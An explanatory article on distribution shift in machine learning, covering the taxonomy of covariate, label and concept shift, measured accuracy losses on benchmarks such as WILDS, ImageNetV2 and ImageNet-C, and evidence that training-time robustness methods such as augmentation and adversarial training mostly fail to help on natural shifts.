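# Robustness of machine learning models to distribution shift, and the limited success of training methods meant to provide it

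## What is distribution shift, and what would robustness to it mean?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is later used on. It is common and can happen when a hospital adopts a model built at another hospital, a clinic buys a new scanner, or a model stays in use for years while the world changes. Models usually become less accurate under these conditions, and their confidence estimates become less reliable. Researchers have proposed many changes to training to prevent this, with limited success.

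One example of the problem is a tumour classifier in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The data are about 450,000 small patches cut from microscope slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier, a neural network trained on patches from three of the hospitals, decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On other patches from the same three hospitals, the network was right 93.2% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Its accuracy fell to 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which the researchers chose because its slides looked most unlike the rest.

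The network did worse on the fifth hospital's slides mostly because it lacked training examples from that hospital, rather than because the slides were harder to read. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slides probably differ between hospitals because of staining. Laboratories dye tissue before they photograph it, and the colours vary from one laboratory to the next. The 93.2% figure is probably a little too high, because the patches used to measure it came from the same thirty slides as the training patches.

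Pathology has moved from small networks of this kind to foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad collections of tissue images and then use for many tasks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve of these models and found them consistently more robust than older networks. But Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found robustness deficits in all twenty models they examined. The models' internal features revealed which hospital a slide came from, with 88–98% accuracy according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study.

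### What a held-out test guarantees

Write x for an input (here a patch), y for its label, and P(x, y) for the joint distribution of the two in the training data. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction. Ideally one would choose the model f with the lowest expected loss over the whole of P, its risk R_P(f). Nobody has the whole of P, only n examples from it. So ordinary training chooses the f that minimizes the average loss on those examples:

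(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out the standard formulation, in which the examples are independent draws from P(x, y) and no other distribution appears. Anyone who trains a model this way and then relies on it elsewhere is assuming that the new data also come from P.

Let Q(x, y) be the distribution in use. The risk there splits into three parts:

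R_Q(f) = training loss + [R_P(f) − training loss] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket measures how much worse the model does on fresh examples from P than on the ones it trained on. Classical theory bounds this quantity, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and developers can estimate it with a held-out test set (examples from P that they keep back from training). The second bracket is the contribution of the shift, which is zero if Q equals P. Otherwise, developers can't estimate its size from the held-out test set, because every example in that set came from P. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one out-of-distribution (OOD).

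Many different models can reach the same held-out score, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such models can behave very differently once the data change. Which one a developer gets may depend on a choice as arbitrary as the random seed. The ten runs of the tumour network differed only in their seeds, yet their accuracies at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 at the fourth. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

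The best model for P is sometimes the wrong one for Q. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so training with ERM led the model to use it. But a lesion that no doctor has looked at yet has no ink around it. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but need not hold elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

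### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The usual taxonomy goes by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y|x) stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. This shift can make the model's predictions worse, even though the right prediction for any given patient has not changed. A model that had learned P(y|x) exactly for all inputs would be unaffected, but real models learn it well only where training data are plentiful, and a model trained on few older patients may not have learned it well for that group.

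In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients because an outbreak has begun. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but the right prediction for a given X-ray has changed. Suppose some finding appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 1% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that finding has about an 8% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and about an 83% chance when it is 5%. A model fitted to the old prevalence will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia during the outbreak.

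Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Redefining a disease is a clear example. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, so a patient with the same measurements could count as septic under one definition but not the other. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learning system, and points out that robustness to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels is impossible. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows why with a two-label task in which the labels' probabilities are swapped for every input. The inputs look the same as before, but any model that was good at the old task is bad at the new one.

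It therefore only makes sense to ask for robustness to a particular class of shifts, under some assumption about what stays the same. Lipton and colleagues point out that the task is impossible without an assumption about how P(x, y) changes, even when the developer already has unlabelled data from the new distribution.

Researchers define these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected definitions of covariate shift and found some that require P(y|x) to stay fixed and one that requires it to change. Their own definitions also restrict covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") to problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Much of the machine learning literature omits these causal restrictions.

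The tumour case can be classified in two ways. Koh and colleagues balanced the data so that half the patches from every hospital contain tumour, which rules out label shift. The stain changes how both tumour and normal tissue look, so P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same. Butler and colleagues list this as a fourth type of shift and give imaging equipment as an example. But a pathologist would presumably give a patch the same label at either hospital. If so, P(y|x) barely changes, and the case also fits covariate shift. The two descriptions are compatible because they factor the same joint distribution differently.

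This ambiguity can lead people to choose the wrong correction. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift. It hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring devices, which produce different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Real shifts also tend to mix the types. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types, and considered them impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare they are more common than not. This seems the better guess, because a hospital with different scanners will often have different patients as well.

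### New domains, changed proportions, altered images

Shifts can also be sorted by where the data come from. Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, each a source with its own distribution P_d and its own weight q_d:

P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d

In a domain shift, the model is applied to domains absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Training on several domains in order to do well on an unseen one is called domain generalization. In a subpopulation shift, the training data includes every group, and only their proportions change. For example, a classifier of toxic online comments can learn to treat any mention of a demographic identity as a sign of toxicity. If comments that mention the identity are rare, these errors barely lower average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

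Some problems involve both conditions that are absent from the training data and groups that are underrepresented in it. In one of the WILDS datasets, the training data are satellite images from before 2013 and the test images date from 2016 or later, so the test years are new. The world regions all appear in the training data, but Africa supplies far fewer images than the Americas.

Researchers also distinguish shifts by how they are produced. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. ImageNetV2 is an example of a natural shift. It is a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and was made by repeating the original collection procedure. Synthetic shifts include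 added noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples, whose pixels an attacker has changed very slightly to cause an error. Synthetic shifts are convenient because an experimenter can apply them to any image and knows exactly what changed. Nobody can list every change in a natural shift, but users of a model mostly face natural shifts. In both kinds, the new examples belong to classes that were present in training. An animal of a species absent from the training data poses a different problem, because none of the model's possible answers would be right.

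### Accuracy and honest confidence

Robustness could mean that accuracy stays high under shift. But a model that is more accurate in general also tends to be more accurate on shifted data, so Taori and colleagues measure "effective robustness", the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

Robustness could also mean that a model stays calibrated even as its accuracy falls. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. If the tumour network's average confidence at the fifth hospital dropped to about 70% along with its accuracy, a pathologist would have some warning and could recheck the doubtful patches. If it still reported 93%, its output would look as trustworthy as it did at the hospitals where the network worked well. BIFOLD describes such an error, in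 which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

Neither property guarantees the other. A model that gives every patch in the balanced tumour dataset a 50% chance of containing tumour is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish patches with tumour from those without.

### Which methods the claim covers

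The claim under examination is that training-time robustness methods have had limited success. Such a method changes the training objective, the data augmentation or the architecture of the network, before deployment and without data from the new distribution, in order to raise accuracy under shift. The main kinds are these:

- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance tissue patches with randomly changed colours.
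- Adversarial training searches for small perturbations that raise the model's error and trains the model on the perturbed examples.
- Invariance penalties add a term to the objective that grows when the model's internal features differ between domains (CORAL compares their means and covariances), or when different domains would need different final classifiers (invariant risk minimization, or IRM).
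- Reweighting of groups, as in group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives more weight in training to the groups or domains with the highest loss.

A training method can do very well when developers know what will change and design the method for that change. Koh and colleagues note, for example, that earlier researchers closed the accuracy gap on a variant of the tumour dataset with augmentation designed for stains. It is harder to make a model robust to a kind of shift that its developers did not foresee.

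Three other approaches fall outside the definition. The first is collecting more varied data. Taori and colleagues put the 30 models trained on substantially more data in a separate category from the 86 with an explicit robustness intervention. The second is domain adaptation, which uses data from the new distribution, typically without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish it from domain generalization on this basis. Some algorithms can be used for either. CORAL began as a domain adaptation method, but Koh and colleagues used it with data from the training hospitals alone. The third is updating a system during use as new data arrive, which Butler and colleagues warn can be infeasible because of privacy rules or a shortage of computing power on site. Adding the extra slide from the fifth hospital does not count as a training-time robustness method either, because it supplied labelled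 data from the test distribution.

The claim that training-time methods have had limited success applies only to methods that try to get more robustness out of existing data. It does not cover pretraining on a larger dataset, although that also happens at training time. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more diverse training data were the main exception to a generally disappointing record, though even these data left much of the gap open.

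## How much accuracy do models lose when the data change?

Under the shifts that researchers have measured, models trained with standard methods lose anywhere from almost no accuracy to more than 30 percentage points. The loss depends on what changed in the data and which score researchers use as the baseline.

### ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 is a very mild test, because its makers tried to match the original test set as closely as possible. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how they did this. They took candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and used only photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction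 who selected it is its "selection frequency". For each class, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the original test images, for a total of 10,000 new images.

All the models were less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In a similar replication of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, models lost between 3 and 15 points.

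Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. The results also count against a more plausible explanation, overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and might have ended up favouring models that happened to suit those images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came out of the longest selection process, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

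They also found that accuracy depended on which images they chose. From the same pool of candidates, they built a test set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. On a test set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The images in all these test sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them.

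Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNetV2 drop to an error in the matching step. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Because the original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, a candidate that eight out of ten workers selected is more likely to have scored above its true frequency than an ImageNet image with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which gives a set of fair coins that look two-headed.

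They worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. Suppose the true selection frequencies s follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr, and n workers judge each image. The frequencies in the replicated test set then follow a mixture of the two:

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. Using more workers reduces that share, but no finite number brings it to zero.

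Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real image to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers confirmed the label of an ImageNet image and 80.7% confirmed that of an ImageNetV2 image, although Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference between the two datasets, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. So the models do make more mistakes on ImageNetV2, but mostly because more of its images have labels that people are also less likely to confirm. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that models fail on new images of the same difficulty.

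### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, avoided the matching problem by corrupting the existing test images. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. The objects and labels stay the same, so any extra errors must come from the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to unfamiliar ones.

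Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark scores each model relative to AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate at strength s of corruption c, the corruption error of a model f is

CE_c = Σₛ E_f(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a newer network that Hendrycks and Dietterich trained only on clean images, scored 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removed much of its advantage.

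A second score compares only the increase in error from clean to corrupted images. ResNet-50 scored 105.0, which means that corruption added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. A rough calculation from the two averages suggests that ResNet-50 misclassified about 60% of the corrupted images. ResNeXt-50, another newer network, had nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 but did better on corrupted images, scoring 68.2 on the mCE and 88.6 on the increase.

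### Losses in practical applications

Sorting Flickr photos into ImageNet classes has few practical uses. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues worked with experts in fields such as ecology, medicine and crop science to choose shifts that arise in their work. The table gives the results of ordinary training on the ten WILDS datasets. The last column gives the type of comparison used for each in-distribution score, and the next part explains these types.

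| Task | Shift | Measure | ID | OOD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue in slide patches | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Train-to-train |
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Train-to-train |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Mixed-to-test |
| Predict biochemical properties of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split |
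| Detect wheat heads in field photos | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | Mixed-to-test |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | Mixed-to-test |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries, worse of urban and rural | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed-to-test |
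| Predict star ratings from reviews | New users, 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average |
| Complete program code | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | Train-to-train |

Macro F1, the measure for the animal photos, is the average of the model's scores on each species. Each score combines the share of that species' photos the model finds with how often the model is right when it names the species. Averaging over species gives rare animals, which ecologists usually care about most, the same weight as common ones.

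One shift can worsen the effect of another. In the land-use dataset, the differences in accuracy between world regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested the model on later years, so a developer who compared regions using images from the training years would have seen little difference.

### How to measure the loss fairly

Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution P and tested on distribution Q. The usual estimate of the loss is A(P→P) − A(P→Q), which requires only one trained model. But it combines two different quantities:

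A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(P→P) − A(Q→Q)] + [A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions when a separate model is trained on each. The second is the accuracy lost by training on P instead of Q when the model is tested on Q, and only this part is due to the shift. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with wheat-head detection, using training images from Europe and test images from elsewhere, including North America. Wheat heads are harder to detect where the plants grow more densely. If the test fields are denser, a model trained on European images will do worse there, but so might a model trained on images of those fields.

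The cleanest solution is to measure the second bracket directly, by training another model on Q and comparing both models on the same test data. Koh and colleagues call this the test-to-test setting. It requires about as many labelled examples from Q as the original training set contains. None of their ten datasets had that many, so they did not use it.

Their main substitute was the mixed-to-test setting, in which they replaced part of the training data with examples from Q, trained a second model on the mixture, and tested both models on Q. The test data are the same for both models, so the difficulty of Q can't explain the gap between them. On the wheat images, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%, so at least 13.7 points of the loss were avoidable with suitable data. The shift may cause a larger loss than this, because a model trained on Q alone might do better than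 the mixed model, which has to fit both distributions.

The train-to-train setting is the usual comparison, A(P→P) − A(P→Q), and doesn't control for differences in difficulty between domains. It is still reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. WILDS randomly splits 323 wildlife cameras and more than 8,000 code repositories, so the test cameras and repositories should be about as hard as the training ones. This is much less safe to assume for the tumour data, which come from only five hospitals. The measured loss there is 22.9 points, but the 11.9 points that the model gained from one extra training slide are a safer lower bound on the accuracy lost to the shift.

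For the toxic comments and the product reviews, Koh and colleagues compared accuracy on the worst groups with the average, which also fails to control for difficulty. Some reviewers write reviews that are hard to interpret, so accuracy for the tenth percentile of users would fall below the average even if nothing had changed between training and testing. For toxic comments, each group contains either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention a given identity, and the 56.0% is the accuracy on the worst group. Part of the gap may therefore reflect lower accuracy on toxic or harmless comments in general.

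The usual comparison, between a model's accuracy in the place its training data came from and its accuracy elsewhere, can be misleading. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports the accuracy of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data, within and across three US states. In Massachusetts, TabPFN was right 83.0% of the time with training data from Massachusetts and 78.0% with data from Arizona, a loss of about 5 points. The usual comparison misses this loss because accuracy with the Arizona data was nearly the same in Arizona, at 78.2%. The comparison can also show a loss when data from another state are better. With the Massachusetts data, accuracy was 3.3 points lower in Michigan than in Massachusetts, but it was still 79.7%, compared with 77.7% using Michigan's own data.

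A fair comparison can also show that a large disparity is not caused by distribution shift. Koh and colleagues examined records of police stops in New York, using models to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. But training models specifically on the groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, did not improve accuracy for them. These groups already made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing had made their records noisier.

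WILDS leaves out the police data and several other datasets in which a real shift caused little loss or a loss that could not be attributed to the shift. Changes in time and product category in Amazon reviews, and in time and users in Yelp reviews, often caused only modest drops. Object recognition for self-driving cars also showed no substantial drop across locations. In a dataset on how proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell, no trained model could handle all the cell types even when its training data covered them, so there was no sound baseline.

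WILDS included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies, and Koh and colleagues used it to show that three algorithms designed for such shifts mostly did no better than ordinary training. But it means that the ten gaps are not a random sample of real shifts, and their average does not predict how much accuracy a hospital or company should expect to lose when it moves a model to new data. The gaps show that serious losses occur in many fields, but they can't be used to estimate how common such losses are.

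### Foundation models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies are old, and many developers now start from foundation models. These newer models still lose accuracy under shift, and their losses vary as much as the older networks' losses did.

*EarthShift* (2026), Doerksen and Kerner's benchmark for Earth observation, pairs datasets that differ in, for example, place, period or sensor. The eight geospatial foundation models they tested did 15–20% worse on average out of distribution, across 11 tasks and five types of shift. The loss was similar across architectures, model sizes, and pretraining and fine-tuning methods. General-purpose vision models and models trained only on labelled data were about as robust, so specialised pretraining seems to have given no particular protection. Because the scores being compared come from different datasets, some of the loss may again be due to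 harder test data.

Artificial damage to satellite images also produces a wide range of losses. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve kinds of corruption in six tasks and found drops in performance from under 1% to over 20%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulated physically realistic changes to such images and found that models with almost equal scores on clean data diverged, and their ranking changed under most of the conditions.

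The problem is harder in climate science because the future conditions of interest have no precedent in the historical record. Climate emulators are machine learning models that approximate the output of slow, physics-based climate simulations. According to *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), much of the research on them includes no out-of-distribution test. Many emulators are also trained on simulations of future scenarios, which makes tests on those scenarios too easy.

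*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested three climate emulators trained only on data for 1850–2014. The tests covered 2015–2023 and two scenarios up to 2100, one with strong cuts in emissions and one with very high emissions. In every case, errors in predicted precipitation were higher than on held-out historical data, by 0.4% to 8.4%. ClimaX, a foundation model, had the largest increase, in the high-emissions scenario, but still had the lowest absolute errors of the three.

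Temperature errors rose by 2.6–8.2% for ClimaX but fell by 1.3–4.6% for the two simpler networks. Agana Navarro and colleagues think that recent temperatures may be easier to predict because the warming trend is so strong. If so, the easier test data offset some of the harm from the shift, and the train-to-train comparison understates that harm. The small percentages are also weak evidence of robustness, because a model that has learned little about the historical climate has less accuracy to lose. All three emulators already had errors of about 0.8 to 1.1 on historical data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators elsewhere.

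*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) found small losses when it tested nine foundation models for tabular data, including several versions of TabPFN, on three tasks. The models predicted voter turnout in the US South using data from other regions, raised blood lead in children using data from households at a different poverty level, and repayment of home loans using data from a sample with a different repayment rate. The study measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The gaps between ROC-AUC on the original and shifted data ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for blood lead. Models pretrained on real tables had the highest scores on the shifted data, but their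 gaps were no smaller than those of models pretrained on synthetic tables.

Loza and colleagues conclude that all nine models degrade systematically under shift. That is a little too strong, because in their breakdown by type of pretraining, a model sometimes did slightly better on the shifted data. The loan result is particularly uncertain because its in-distribution test set has only 278 cases, which gives a sampling error of roughly 0.03 in the ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is also a poor way to detect label shift, which the loan data are supposed to represent. If only the repayment rate changes, the ROC-AUC stays the same, even if the model's predicted probabilities of repayment have become badly wrong.

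## Do methods that resist artificial image corruption also help on natural shifts?

Methods that resist artificial image corruption mostly do not help on natural shifts. Researchers have trained image classifiers that cope well with noise, blur and adversarial perturbations, and have often treated success on such tests as a sign of general robustness. Taori and colleagues checked this by including unmodified photographs in an evaluation of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, with about a billion predictions in all. They found that gains on artificial changes rarely carried over to natural ones. The exceptions are mainly cases where the two are similar, such as simulated and real blur.

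### How augmentation and adversarial training work

Data augmentation minimizes the same average loss as ERM, but applies a random alteration t to each image, such as added noise or a change of colour, and keeps the label:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

A model can do well on this objective only if it gives the right answer for many versions of the same image.

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most damaging one within a limit:

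(1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

δ is a change to the pixel values, and ε limits its size. If ε is 4/255 per pixel, for example, no colour value can change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, move all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, trim the total change back to the limit, and repeat. The model then trains on the resulting image.

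In both methods, the developer decides in advance which changes to train the network to ignore, such as noise or tiny perturbations. Developers hope the network will then also ignore other irrelevant differences, such as those between two cameras.

### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing two models only by their accuracy on shifted data is misleading, because one may score higher just because it was more accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to one. Comparing only the drops doesn't work either, because the accuracy of a model that guesses at random doesn't drop at all.

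Their solution is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To estimate β, they take only the models trained on the standard ImageNet data without a robustness method, convert both accuracies with the function logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line:

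logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

The logit stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, becomes larger than a step from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits.

Two models from the ImageNetV2 replication give a rough estimate of the line. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the most accurate model from 82.9% to 72.2%, so a ≈ 0.908 and b ≈ −0.479. For a standard accuracy of 80%, logit(0.80) is 1.386, so logit(β) = 0.908 × 1.386 − 0.479 = 0.780, and the expected accuracy is 68.6%. If the two hypothetical models had faced this shift, the first would have ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points. The second has a higher shifted accuracy, but the line predicts 82.0% for it, so its ρ would be 76 − 82.0 = −6.0 points.

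A method can also raise ρ by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained with the method to the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

One of their ResNet-50 networks shows why both measures are necessary. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 47.9%. Its effective robustness ρ on ImageNetV2 was +1.35 points, compared with −0.77 for the ordinary ResNet-50, so by ρ alone the method looks helpful. But with the rough line above, these figures imply an ImageNetV2 accuracy of about 38% for the adversarially trained network and 63% for the ordinary one, a τ of around −25 points. A useful method should have positive ρ and τ.

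### The models and the tests

The 86 models with a robustness method include adversarially trained networks, networks trained with many kinds of augmentation, and networks with a modified architecture, such as added filters that make the output less sensitive to small movements of the image. Another 30 models used much more training data than ImageNet provides. The full list in the paper's appendix also contains 88 standard models, which gives the correct total of 204. The main text gives only 78 standard models. It probably leaves out ten ResNet-50s that the researchers trained themselves, mostly on parts of ImageNet, since the list has exactly ten standard models with no outside source.

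Most of the test conditions are synthetic. They include 38 types of corruption, most at several strengths, as well as adversarial attacks and images redrawn in the style of paintings. The natural shifts come from seven datasets, which Taori and colleagues sort into three types: new collections of images, neighbouring frames of a video, and images selected because a particular model had misclassified them.

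### New collections of images

This type covers ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in unusual positions and cluttered scenes) and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Among standard models, the line predicting shifted accuracy from standard accuracy explained essentially all of the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust frames.

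Models with a robustness method mostly lay close to the same line as standard models. Among those at least as accurate on ImageNet as an ordinary ResNet-50, ρ on ImageNetV2 ranged from −1.2 to +0.75 points. Standard models in the same accuracy range varied from −0.9 to +0.5 points, so the best result from a robustness method is barely distinguishable from ordinary variation.

Among highly accurate models, the best gain that Taori and colleagues single out on ImageNetV2 is that of EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, whose accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The model learned from 300 million additional images, which puts it in the group trained on more data, and its gain did not come from augmentation or adversarial training.

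Results were better on YTBB-Robust, whose frames come from YouTube videos. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise had 3.6 and 4.0. Compressed video may look more like compressed or noisy training images, though Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. The test set has only 2,530 images, and its categories match ImageNet's poorly. The same networks also did not show consistent gains on the other natural shifts.

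### Neighbouring video frames

A classifier may label an object correctly in one video frame and wrongly in the next, even when the two frames look almost identical to a person. To measure this, researchers choose an anchor frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. The standard accuracy, acc₁, is measured on anchor frames only. For acc₂, a model gets credit only if it classifies every frame in the set correctly. Adversarial training is also meant to resist small, hardly visible differences that cause errors, so it should do better on this natural shift than on any other.

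Adversarially trained models did well on effective robustness, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the average τ for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on the second. The 6.7-point average also includes other architectures. For ResNet-50 variants alone, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 4.3 points.

The adversarially trained networks changed their answers less from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy. However, they misclassified so many more anchor frames that the ordinary ResNet-50 classified more whole sets of frames correctly on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent was again the only model with both high accuracy and a substantial ρ on the two video tests.

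### ImageNet-A and its bend

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, taken from a large number of labelled images on Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. When accuracy on the other natural shifts is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, models lie along a line. On ImageNet-A, the plot bends sharply at the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that point score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

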